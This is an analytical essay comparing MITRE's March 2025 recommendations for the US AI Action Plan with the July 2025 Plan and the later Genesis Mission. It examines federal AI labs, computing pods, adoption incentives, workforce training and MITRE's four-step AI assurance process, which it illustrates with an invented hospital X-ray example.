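# MITRE's March 2025 recommendations for the US AI Action Plan

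## MITRE, the White House consultation and the July 2025 plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in the AI Action Plan, a new national policy document on artificial intelligence. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, replied on March 13 with a 15-page filing titled *MITRE's Response to the OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (MITRE, 2025). MITRE mainly wanted the government to set up AI research labs with companies and universities, and to speed up the adoption of AI using "AI assurance", which means assessing and monitoring AI models to judge how trustworthy they are and what risks they carry. It also wanted stronger security for AI companies and data centers, and more training for workers.

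The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Plan) on July 23, 2025. Parts of it closely resemble MITRE's proposals, but others, including some of the most prominent, cover subjects that MITRE did not address.

MITRE operates several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government pays for and outside organizations run. In the filing, MITRE said it had more than 9,000 staff and had applied AI with federal agencies for over 50 years. It may not lobby, but it may answer a public call for comments. It sells no products, has no owners or shareholders, and does not compete with industry. MITRE concluded that its work is therefore "truly objective and data-driven", free of political and commercial pressure. That claim goes too far, because although having no shareholders removes one source of bias, MITRE works for federal agencies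 and has an institutional interest in some of what it recommended to them.

### From the executive order to the Plan

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it US policy to sustain and enhance American "AI dominance". In the order, Trump gave his science adviser, his AI and crypto czar and his national security adviser 180 days to lead work on an action plan. The Plan came out on July 23, one day after the deadline.

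The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran the consultation through a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a federal agency invites public comments before deciding on a policy. The National Science Foundation published the notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), in the Federal Register on February 6 (90 FR 9088), because a coordination office at the foundation collected the replies for OSTP. Comments were due by March 15. Each person or institution could send one reply of at most 15 pages, and MITRE used all 15.

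In its notice, OSTP said the Plan would set out priority actions to preserve American dominance and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation. It described Biden's order as a burden that had held companies back. It invited concrete proposals on about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, open source development, "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", cybersecurity, education, procurement and export controls.

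Anyone who read the notice could tell which arguments the White House would welcome, and MITRE wrote its filing accordingly. It urged the government to foster innovation "rather than stifle it", described its governance ideas as "lean, practical processes with minimal federal footprint", and cited Executive Order 14179 in a footnote. This tone was common. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper on the comments (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), found that the private sector broadly supported American leadership and light-touch regulation, while civil society groups put more weight on risk and accountability.

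MITRE asked for more than deregulation. It wanted "robust" policies where none yet exist, clear regulatory guidelines for sensitive uses such as self-driving vehicles, and standards for auditing AI systems. Despite the executive summary's language about unleashing AI, much of the filing consists of things for the government to build, fund or write rules for.

### What the two documents contain

The filing opens with a scheme, taken from a 2023 MITRE paper, for deciding how the government should support a technology. Technologies pass through four stages: basic research, applied research, product development and commercial sale. Each of four "acceleration levers" (types of public-private action) suits a different point in that process. For example, grants and national challenge competitions suit quantum AI, which is still at the research stage. Fraud detection in banking is already on the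 market, so industry standards and tax credits for adopters are more useful. MITRE wanted the Plan's drafters to assess how mature each AI technology was and then choose the matching lever.

Four areas of recommendations follow:

- On innovation, MITRE proposed partnerships in which government, industry and universities share computing power and data and work together in "Federal Frontier Labs" on public problems that offer companies little profit.
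- On adoption, it proposed pilot projects, AI assurance, incentives and legal protection for early adopters, and looser rules on procurement and data sharing.
- On security, it proposed protection for data centers, models and supply chains, vetting of staff at private AI companies, and quicker exchange of information about attacks.
- On the workforce, it proposed AI teaching in schools, retraining for workers, and courses that employers help to design.

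The Plan has three pillars, which the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* overview lists as accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. The pillars contain thirty headings, each with a short statement of strategy and a list of recommended actions. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who did most of the drafting, said in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that there are more than 90 actions, and that he aimed for ones agencies could take at once with their existing legal authority and money. The Plan names the agency that should carry out most of them. MITRE, by contrast, usually addressed "the federal government" and rarely gave a task to a particular agency, which makes it harder to match its proposals with the Plan's item by item.

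None of the 90-odd actions is binding. Ball called the Plan a "should" document with no "shalls", and OSTP has no budget or formal power to make an agency comply. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, described the Plan as an advisory document without the force of law. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it that did bind agencies. They dealt with "woke AI" in the federal government, faster federal permits for data centers, and the export of American AI technology. MITRE had made no proposal on any of these. It discussed export controls to keep technology away from rivals, but not how to increase sales to friendly countries.

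The Plan covers four large subjects that MITRE's proposals do not.

The first is open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and modify them. The Plan has a section on these models. Its text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to help smaller firms adopt them. MITRE's filing uses the word "open" when discussing open science, open-source intelligence and interoperable system designs, but never the release of models. MITRE did want modular designs that would keep buyers from depending on one supplier, which serves a similar purpose.

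MITRE's recommendations also do not address state AI laws. They mention states only as bodies that the federal government might encourage to add AI to school curricula. Under the Plan, federal agencies that award AI-related funding should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. The Plan also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

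MITRE and the White House also differed clearly on ideological bias. The White House recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. MITRE wrote in general terms about AI that aligns with "American interests and values". It did not propose testing models' politics or making them a criterion for buying models.

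MITRE did not address permits, land or environmental review, although permitting is the first heading in the Plan's infrastructure pillar. It discussed data centers at length, but as computing capacity that the government should have and as buildings that need guarding. It treated energy mainly as a field in which to apply AI, for instance to make the grid more reliable.

MITRE gave no reasons for these omissions. The page limit must have played some part. MITRE cannot lobby and works for whichever party is in power, so it may well have wanted to avoid a fight over state laws or "woke" chatbots. This is a weaker explanation for leaving out open models and data centers, since OSTP had listed both as topics.

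Other commenters raised most of the subjects in the Plan that MITRE had not. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported in a roundup of the main submissions that Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable wanted federal law to override state AI rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued for open models. OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security asked for faster permits. But IAPP found that only a few of the organizations had made ideological bias a priority, so the administration probably added that subject itself.

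Just Security's roundup was partly wrong about MITRE. It grouped MITRE with OpenAI and Google as wanting better access to data "while preserving fair use protections". Fair use is the copyright doctrine that AI developers rely on when they train models on other people's work. MITRE's filing called for high-quality data sets and for policies that deal properly with intellectual property and data rights, but it contains nothing about fair use.

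### Why a resemblance does not show influence

Agreement between the Plan and MITRE's filing does not by itself show that MITRE influenced the Plan. The Plan does not credit MITRE, but that is little evidence against influence, because OSTP required every commenter to include a statement letting the government reuse the contents "without attribution". MITRE's cover page includes the statement word for word.

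The government released the replies on April 24, and the think tank IFP then sorted them with the help of AI. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports 10,068 submissions, about 93% of them from individuals. IFP identified 721 from organizations (IAPP counted 755) and extracted 4,784 separate recommendations from the submissions it had singled out as substantive. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 721 security, 662 talent and education, and 462 basic science. Within those groups, IFP found repeated calls for new research centers, security standards at leading AI labs and retraining programs, all of which resemble MITRE's proposals. If OSTP took an idea of this kind from the comments, it could have come from any of dozens of submissions.

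Many submissions on a subject did not guarantee its inclusion in the Plan, either. IFP estimated that about 95% of the individual submissions were about AI and copyright, but IAPP found no mention of copyright in the Plan.

Many of the ideas were also older than the consultation. MITRE built the filing partly from its own earlier papers, going back to 2021, and had issued policy memos on AI in 2024. It said its proposed Federal Frontier Labs could build on an existing Energy Department initiative. On its website, MITRE described the workforce section as an extension of a "decade-old playbook" for training cybersecurity staff. The government also had work in progress. For example, the Plan recommends a new national strategy on AI research and development, but OSTP had consulted the public on that strategy before the Plan came out, so a match with MITRE's filing on this point is very little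 evidence of who influenced whom. In its reply to that second consultation, MITRE (2025) referred back to its March filing on the importance of basic and applied research.

Ball's account of the drafting suggests that the comments may have had some influence. He told Statecraft that many of them were very helpful and a small number "extremely useful", and singled out those on power for data centers. But he had done most of the research behind the Plan before he joined the White House, and by late April, roughly six weeks after the comment deadline, the text was already about 75% similar to the published version. The next two and a half months were spent mostly on negotiation with the agencies, each of which reviewed the items that concerned it. Ball likened this to 20 or even 40 separate reviews running at once. Agency officials were therefore another source of changes, and they had far better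 access to the draft than outside commenters did.

Several other organizations saw their own work in the Plan or the accompanying executive orders. The day after publication, the White House press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise for the Plan. In it, the AI company Anthropic stated that many of the recommendations "reflect" its response to the RFI. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors was pleased that the Plan included several of its recommendations, and the Business Software Alliance said that the Plan advanced some of its key proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a statement by IST (2025), was "heartened" to see issues it had raised in the executive orders. These organizations may all be right, since CSET judged that the Plan incorporates many of the respondents' recommendations. But organizations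 that share an idea will all recognize it in the Plan, so none of these statements is good evidence of who influenced what.

Researchers who study public comments face this problem even when the records are much better. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations and reviews earlier work on influence. Earlier studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found, at best, weak links between what commenters ask for and what agencies decide. The paper also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Those were mostly formal rules, for which the law requires agencies to consider comments. For the Plan, OSTP promised only to take comments "into consideration" and did not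 have to reply to them.

It is also unclear why any given MITRE proposal is missing from the Plan. OSTP may have rejected the proposal on its merits, or may have liked it but had no room. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2025, Ball recalled "a lot of great ideas" in the public comments that OSTP had turned down to keep the Plan short and focused (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025).

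## Federal research labs, shared computing and government adoption of AI

MITRE's proposals on research and adoption start from its scheme for matching federal help to a technology's maturity. MITRE placed neuromorphic computing, which imitates how biological neurons process information, at the first stage, basic research or "invention". Few companies will fund this work alone because the payoff is distant and uncertain. The next stages are applied research, such as models that predict whether a drug candidate will work, and product development, such as customer service bots. The last stage includes the recommendation engines that online shops use to suggest products, which already sell widely and would gain little from a basic research grant.

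Each lever has its own tools:

- "Stimulate" means grants, tax incentives and research competitions, which lower the risk for institutions that invest in unproven ideas.
- "Mobilize" means innovation hubs, test environments and workshops that involve future users early, along with clear rules for sensitive products.
- "Demonstrate" means pilot projects that use federal facilities and data to show that a product works in practice.
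- "Engage" means tax credits, grants and expert help for businesses that adopt a mature product.

The principle is sensible, but MITRE's examples show how hard it is to apply. MITRE listed healthcare diagnostic tools as already commercial, then as a field that needs government demonstrations, and later as one where companies may lack a clear market incentive. Each description may be true of some diagnostic tools, but then "diagnostics" is too broad a category for choosing a type of support. MITRE did not say how to measure maturity. It suggested that a reformed National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across agencies, could coordinate the support. The White House did not use the scheme in the Plan.

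### Federal Frontier Labs

MITRE proposed Federal Frontier Labs, in which the companies that build the most advanced models would join government and university researchers to take AI "beyond current, commercially viable models". The labs would apply AI to open science in physics, biology and healthcare. For defense, they would work on logistics, cyber operations and predicting when equipment needs maintenance. For intelligence, they would improve the analysis of public sources, images and intercepted signals.

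The labs would also work on technical problems that are very important to federal agencies. These include building models small enough to run on equipment with little power or space, and federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without handing over their data.

MITRE wrote in a follow-up filing in May 2025 that companies would continue developing general-purpose models, while the federal labs would adapt those models to government missions and use federal data to train specialized ones for areas such as healthcare, defense and intelligence. The labs would also work with universities to look for alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

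The difference from the existing national laboratories is less clear, because those laboratories already have supercomputers, do classified work and cooperate with AI companies. MITRE cited Los Alamos National Laboratory's work with OpenAI as something the new labs could expand. The new element would be a single program across all three fields, with AI companies as members and not only suppliers. MITRE did not say how many labs it wanted, what they would cost, who would run them, or whether they would be new institutions.

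### Does the government need its own AI research?

MITRE argues that companies neglect some public needs because they offer little profit, while the government has missions and data that no company has. It therefore recommends that the government build its own research capacity, with companies as partners.

Companies neglect some needs, but fewer than MITRE's list of priorities implies. A tool that interprets one agency's benefit rules, for example, may have only one customer. But drug discovery, chip design and factory automation, all on the list, are large commercial markets. In May, MITRE wrote that federal research challenges should go where private investment is unlikely to advance American leadership, then named the same fields again. The argument is stronger for particular problems within these fields, such as securing the older chips still used in critical systems, than for the fields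 as a whole.

MITRE's argument about data is stronger, because federal agencies hold health, defense and intelligence records that companies cannot simply buy. MITRE added that commercial AI is available to every country, so exclusive data could give the United States an advantage that rivals cannot copy.

The White House has given two accounts of how good the data are. In the Plan, it warned that other countries "have raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the November 24 executive order that created a national program of AI for science, Trump called the federal scientific datasets the world's largest collection. Both could be true if much of the federal data is poorly prepared for training AI. The order gave the Energy Department 120 days to choose a first set of data and models, and called for work on digitizing and standardizing them.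 MITRE also assumed that agencies should use such data to train specialized models, but didn't compare these with general-purpose models given secure access to the same records, which might do as well for many tasks.

Even if both premises are right, the conclusion does not follow, because agencies could hire companies to bring their models to government data in a secure facility. A better reason for in-house research is that agencies need people who can judge what companies sell them and continue the work if a supplier loses interest. MITRE raised concerns about dependence on single suppliers when discussing how to design AI systems, but did not use them to justify the labs.

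Federal labs would also struggle to match companies' scale. MITRE noted that companies were building data center campuses that draw a gigawatt of power, but it proposed nothing comparable for the government. The labs could plausibly lead in specialized models, but they are unlikely to overtake companies in general-purpose ones. By May, MITRE was no longer suggesting that they should try.

### Computing pods and Grand Challenges

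MITRE proposed that the government buy ready-made, self-contained "exascale AI-computing pods" and install them at existing computing centers to give government researchers computing power quickly. Exascale means at least a billion billion calculations a second, but MITRE did not specify the numerical precision of those calculations. AI hardware can do far more calculations a second at lower precision, so an "exascale" pod could be much less powerful than an exascale supercomputer.

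The pods would serve three levels of sensitivity:

- open science, at the Energy Department's national laboratories
- restricted but unclassified work, at military laboratories, FFRDCs or research centers affiliated with universities
- classified work, at national security data centers

MITRE said the pods could be working within 12 months of authorization. That estimate excludes the time needed to win approval and funding, which may well take longer. The technical timeline looks realistic, since the Energy Department later brought a full supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year.

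The labs and pods would work on Grand Challenges, large national goals that government, industry and universities would define together. MITRE's March list covered biotechnology, semiconductors, domestic energy, advanced manufacturing and cybersecurity. In May, MITRE added national security and efficient government, for a total of seven. These are broad fields and not yet goals. "Use AI to improve grid reliability" gives researchers a direction but no way to know when they have succeeded.

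### The Plan's research measures

The Plan does not include Federal Frontier Labs or pods, but its separate recommendations cover much of the same ground. In AGORA's copy of the text, the closest match to a new kind of lab is a recommendation for long-term agreements with "Focused-Research Organizations", which are usually small nonprofit teams set up to solve one scientific problem. Like MITRE, the White House called for investment in new AI paradigms. It also called for investment in automated laboratories, which MITRE had not mentioned.

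The White House wanted to expand the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation program that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models, much of it from companies. NAIRR serves researchers and educators across the country, whereas MITRE wanted the pods mainly for government missions. The White House also recommended secure computing at the foundation and the Energy Department, where researchers could use restricted federal data, and wider use of classified computing by agencies. These two recommendations are closer to MITRE's upper levels of sensitivity, but neither includes a deadline or specifies a type of machine.

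The Plan covers scientific data in far more detail than MITRE's filing, which gave the subject one short paragraph. The White House recommended minimum quality standards for data used in training, credit in grant reviews for researchers who have released useful datasets, and an online portal for controlled access to federal data. It also suggested a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal land.

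Much of this work falls to the National Science Foundation. Soon after the Plan came out, the foundation said it would unveil the next phase of NAIRR and new funding for its AI institutes (AIP, 2025). In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was "gutting" the agency it relied on to carry out the Plan. MITRE's proposals have the same weakness, since nearly all of them need money and MITRE did not estimate what any of them would cost.

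### The Genesis Mission

Trump's November 2025 order comes much closer to Federal Frontier Labs than anything in the Plan. It requires the Energy Department to build a shared platform that combines laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal datasets and AI models for particular sciences. The department must also write standard agreements for participating companies, settle who owns the resulting inventions and vet the platform's users. It lists OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI among its partners.

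The order also called for at least 20 national challenges covering six areas, including biotechnology, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and nuclear energy. These four correspond to four of MITRE's five March topics, but this is weak evidence of influence because almost any list of important technologies would include them.

Genesis closely matches the open science labs MITRE proposed, but not the defense and intelligence labs. National security is among its aims, but the order sets up no research program on military logistics or intelligence analysis. Genesis also focuses mostly on using AI to speed up science, while MITRE wanted the labs to advance AI itself as well. MITRE had suggested building on the Energy Department's own AI initiative, so the department had a starting point for Genesis without MITRE's help.

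The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. The Department of Energy's first-anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges (up from 26), and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from partners. A $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In October, the department added $159 million in larger "phase II" awards and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

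These figures measure activity, not yet scientific results. Among the department's featured projects, Prometheus, a group of 32 partners led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to apply AI to nuclear power from plant design to operation. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. Both fit MITRE's energy challenge, which lacked a measurable target like GridFM's.

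The government chose large supercomputers over pods. Lux entered the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 in November 2026. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that it is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the chipmaker AMD and the Energy Department. The department's nuclear security agency plans two more at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). This approach gives national laboratories the dedicated AI computing that MITRE wanted, but does not provide it to the wider set of host institutions in MITRE's filing.

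Long-term funding is less secure because the order depends on money from Congress. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads Genesis, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that for the program to last, Congress needs to spend more on research and write the program into law. Gil has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The dispute matters to the comparison with MITRE because MITRE asked for more money for basic AI research, which is different from moving money from other sciences into AI projects.

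### Getting companies and agencies to use AI

MITRE saw lack of expertise, unclear business effects and regulation as the main barriers to adoption. It proposed AI assurance as one remedy, since buyers are more likely to use a tested system. MITRE also wanted company-led pilot projects, with government support, in areas where the market offers little incentive. Agencies would develop prototypes for their own needs, then pass the working ones to industry as models to copy. Modular designs with standard connections would let agencies combine parts from several suppliers, including small firms.

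Supporting early adopters has a good economic rationale, although MITRE did not spell it out. Other hospitals can learn from the mistakes of the first one to try a new AI tool without repeating them, so each has a reason to wait. A public pilot can overcome this reluctance if its results are published, including the failures. MITRE wanted the government to publicize successful demonstrations and did not mention unsuccessful ones.

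The case for tax credits and legal protection is weaker. A credit for adopting AI also goes to companies that would have adopted it anyway. MITRE wanted legal frameworks to protect early adopters from "undue risk", but did not say which risks or whose claims the law should limit. If a hospital is no longer liable for a faulty diagnostic tool, patients bear more of the losses and the hospital has less reason to check the tool first. Making protection depend on proper testing would reduce this problem and fit MITRE's views on assurance, but MITRE did not make that connection explicit.

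The White House agreed that slow adoption was the main bottleneck and called for a "try-first" culture. Its closest measure to the legal protection MITRE proposed was the regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. In AGORA's copy of the Plan, participants must commit to sharing their data and results openly. This is narrower than MITRE's proposal and better designed, because other companies and the public get something in return. In the Plan, the White House proposed no general tax credit for adopting AI, but it asked the Treasury to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free.

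MITRE asked for faster procurement without saying which rules to change. The White House made a more concrete proposal for a purchasing "toolbox", run by the General Services Administration (GSA), that would let any agency choose among several AI models. Unlike MITRE, it also called for agencies to give language models, and training in their use, to all employees whose work could benefit.

The GSA moved quickly, and in August 2025 it opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. It also announced deals under which OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their products for $1. USAi closely matches the Plan's toolbox, and its choice of models suits MITRE's wish to avoid lock-in. The $1 prices could work against that wish, because an agency whose staff have built their routines around a nearly free product may find it hard to leave when the price goes up.

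MITRE proposed AI lessons in schools, basic AI skills for everyone, and retraining through online courses and community colleges, with attention to rural and low-income workers. Companies would help design courses, fund apprenticeships and commit to hiring graduates. Their involvement is the most useful part of the proposal, because retraining helps little if no job follows. The White House also backed AI skills, retraining and courses designed with employers, and it added training for the electricians and technicians who build data centers and a research hub to track AI's effect on jobs. MITRE mostly assumed that displaced workers could move into AI-related roles and did not propose measuring whether they do. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) announced a fellowship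 for graduate students to do research at national laboratories and companies.

### MITRE's own interest

MITRE stood to gain from some of these ideas. It runs six FFRDCs, and it named FFRDCs as possible hosts for the restricted computing clusters. It already had a similar facility, the Federal AI Sandbox, which uses an NVIDIA supercomputer. Agencies can use the sandbox through their existing contracts with MITRE's centers, according to a MITRE press release. The March filing does not mention the sandbox, but in May MITRE cited it in a footnote as an example of the secure computing it was recommending, and suggested that FFRDCs could act as "catalysts" for the Grand Challenges.

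A nonprofit can still want more work, staff and influence, so MITRE's answer that it has no owners and does not compete with industry does not remove this interest. Agencies can also generally give work to an FFRDC without opening it to other bidders, so more work for FFRDCs could mean less for private contractors, despite the promise not to compete.

The proposal could still be right. FFRDCs are used to handling sensitive data, MITRE stated on its first page that it operates several, and it also named other kinds of host. But an independent comparison of hosts is needed before concluding that FFRDCs are a good choice.

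Since then MITRE has received federal money for work that the government links to the Plan. On December 22, 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both. NIST said the centers would carry forward recommendations in the Plan and draw on MITRE's experience with FFRDCs. In August 2026, NIST included the centers in its contribution to Genesis as two-year projects whose results should pass to industry. The manufacturing center has started with drones and aims to use AI to increase production capability tenfold.

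The centers closely match MITRE's proposals. Its March list of challenges included both manufacturing and cybersecurity, and its model for prototypes was to hand working technology to industry. The award shows that MITRE can be paid for the kind of work it recommends, but not that MITRE shaped the Plan to win the money. MITRE and NIST had worked together for years, and $20 million is only about $2,200 for each of MITRE's 9,000 employees.

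## AI assurance and the testing of AI systems

One of MITRE's remedies for slow adoption was AI assurance, which a footnote in the filing defines as only the assessment and monitoring of models. An earlier MITRE paper, *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), defined it more broadly as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout the life of an AI-enabled system. That process includes fixing problems as well as finding them, and it covers the whole system (a robot with its sensors, software and operators, for example), not only the model. The filing cites the 2024 paper, so the footnote is probably a loose summary of the same idea.

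Assurance overlaps with evaluation, red teaming, auditing and regulation. An evaluation is a test, for example of how often a model gets a diagnosis wrong. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system fail. Both produce evidence for assurance, but someone still has to decide what to test, whether the results are good enough and what to do if they are not. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes assurance from auditing on the grounds that audits are more punitive, while assurance can be more constructive. Regulation has legal force, so a regulator can require assurance before allowing a product on the market, but a company can also do assurance work voluntarily.

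### The four steps

Robbins and colleagues divided assurance into four steps, which MITRE repeated in its May 2025 filing on research. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that radiologists read those first. The hospital and its figures are invented.

**Discover assurance needs.** The team works out what the system is for, what it will interact with and how people might misuse it, then writes testable requirements. The hospital decides the tool must catch at least 95% of collapsed lungs. It also learns that many of its X-rays come from portable bedside machines, and that night staff might treat an unflagged image as clear.

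**Characterize and prioritize risks.** The team estimates how severe and likely each risk is, then ranks the risks by their importance to this use. Robbins and colleagues stressed this for general-purpose models, whose risks in a specific use may be poorly understood even when their general risks are well understood. At the hospital, a missed collapsed lung is rare but can kill, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. Poor results on portable X-rays rank high because these X-rays are used for the sickest patients, who cannot leave their beds.

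To evaluate risks, the team tests the parts, the whole system and how people use it. The hospital runs the tool on 2,000 old X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. The tool detects 92 of those 100 cases, but its detection rate is lower on images from portable machines (34 of 40, or 85%) than on images from fixed ones (58 of 60, or 97%). It also raises 95 false alarms, so about half of its alerts are wrong.

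**Manage risks.** The team reduces or avoids the risks it can and records the rest. The hospital uses the tool only on images from fixed machines, still has radiologists read every X-ray, and warns night staff that there may be a problem even when the tool gives no alert. It will test the tool again after each software update. Some uncertainty remains, because two more misses among those 60 cases would have put the tool below the 95% target.

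A fix can create new problems, so the team repeats the steps until the remaining risk is acceptable. The team records the results in an "AI Assurance Plan", which names the people responsible and explains how to handle monitoring, incidents and later changes to the system.

MITRE tried the process on a prototype robot that finds hospital patients and measures their vital signs with a camera. The main hazards were that the robot could mix up patients or get lost. The team redesigned the software so that a mix-up would take a series of unlikely, independent failures, and added a separate indoor positioning system. On a second pass, the team identified 58 risks, and tests in simulation, on the robot and with human participants suggested that the design controlled them adequately. The team also wrote procedures for monitoring and updates, which a hospital would depend on for years after buying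 such a robot, but did not put them into practice.

Robbins and colleagues also piloted the process on four other systems, including a policy search tool and a biometric system. These quick studies show that the process can find problems early, but they did not measure whether assured systems later fail less often or gain more users.

### Does assurance speed up adoption?

MITRE argues that organizations hold back from AI because they cannot judge what might go wrong. Assurance gives them evidence, and those with good reason to be confident will then adopt AI. MITRE therefore says the government should invest in assurance and promote it, while keeping its own role small.

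Some evidence supports the starting point. Robbins and colleagues cited a poll by MITRE and Harris in which only 48% of Americans believed AI was safe and secure. The poll covered the public rather than the managers who decide what a company buys. However, in the Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, the White House also blamed organizations' slow adoption partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk.

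The next part of the argument is weaker, because honest assurance sometimes gives an organization reason to wait. The hospital in the illustration rejected the tool for all its portable X-rays. Robbins and colleagues accepted that some people may find the remaining risk too high even after the process is complete. Assurance should speed adoption of systems that work and slow adoption of those that don't, so the net effect depends on how many of each are on the market. Sorting systems this way would still be good, but MITRE presented assurance mainly as a way to move faster, and a government that judges it by adoption rates has a reason to prefer lenient tests.

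MITRE did not say who should pay for testing. A developer that pays for its own assessment gives the assessor a reason to please it. If every buyer pays, hundreds of hospitals may repeat the same test, and small ones may not be able to afford it. Some testing has to be local, as the portable X-rays show, but much of it could be shared. This is a good argument for public funding, though such funding is hard to reconcile with a "minimal federal footprint".

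MITRE also did not say in March who should do the checking. Robbins and colleagues had described separate roles for testers, regulators who authorize a system, and organizations that monitor it afterwards, and said the testers could be internal or independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* favors outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest. In May, MITRE said the government should rely on the regulators that already oversee each sector, and that assurance research should help them with products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. This approach leaves a gap for AI products with no obvious regulator.

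Another weakness of voluntary assurance is that the makers of poor products have the least reason to volunteer. It can still work if buyers insist on it and can compare the results, but comparing them would be hard at present. In *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, Stanley, Ferguson and Korman counted more than 50 assurance frameworks, with no standard approach or common vocabulary. Two vendors could call their products "assured" and mean different things.

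Voluntary assurance is probably enough when the buyer of an AI tool bears the losses if it fails, but not when other people do. A company that buys a bad tool for summarizing meetings can cancel the contract. A patient whose hospital buys a bad diagnostic tool had no say in the purchase and may never learn that AI was involved.

### What MITRE requested in March 2025

MITRE recommended standards and practices for auditing AI systems, more transparency about how they work, and test environments for prototypes and pilot projects. It also suggested combining assurance with existing security rules such as NIST 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls, to get systems into use quickly.

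MITRE did not say whether audits should be compulsory, who would carry them out or what developers would have to disclose. It hoped that transparency would show how AI "makes decisions", but showing this is partly a technical problem. The White House acknowledged in the Plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. An auditor can examine training records, test results and logs of what a system did, but for many models cannot yet fully explain why the system did it.

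The filing does not propose a national evaluation body, a network of test laboratories or government testing of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models). MITRE had, however, proposed a network of laboratories in July 2024, with one to support each sector, and did so again in May 2025. The May version would give the labs secure data and simulated working environments, and could link them to the Federal Frontier Labs. Shared labs would partly solve the problem of who pays. They could also benefit MITRE, which in 2024 offered its own AI Assurance and Discovery Lab as the model.

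### What MITRE had proposed in 2024

MITRE had asked for much more eight months earlier, in two memos to the next presidential administration. *AI Red Teaming* (2024) covered adversarial testing, and *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024) covered wider rules.

| Subject | July 2024 memos | March 2025 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Require the four steps and a written plan | Invest in assurance and promote it |
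| Red teaming | Mandatory and independent before agencies buy high-risk systems, and during use | No proposal |
| Test results | Publish reports on government systems where appropriate | General support for transparency |
| Auditability | An executive order requiring it, with disclosure of training data and underlying models | Audit standards, with no stated duty to comply |
| Alignment research | More federal funding | No proposal |
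| National AI Center of Excellence | Create one to coordinate assurance, red teaming and applied research | No proposal |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. MITRE wanted a common vocabulary for it and controlled settings for risky experiments, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Even in 2024, MITRE did not want to limit progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In the filing, it kept a few ideas from the memos, such as guidelines to separate legitimate research from malicious use and faster sharing of information about attacks.

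MITRE did not explain why it dropped or softened the rest. A new requirement to disclose training data would have applied to AI developers generally, including those with no government customers, while mandatory red teaming before a federal purchase would have fallen mainly on agencies and the companies that choose to sell to them. MITRE pointed out that an administration could use its purchasing powers immediately.

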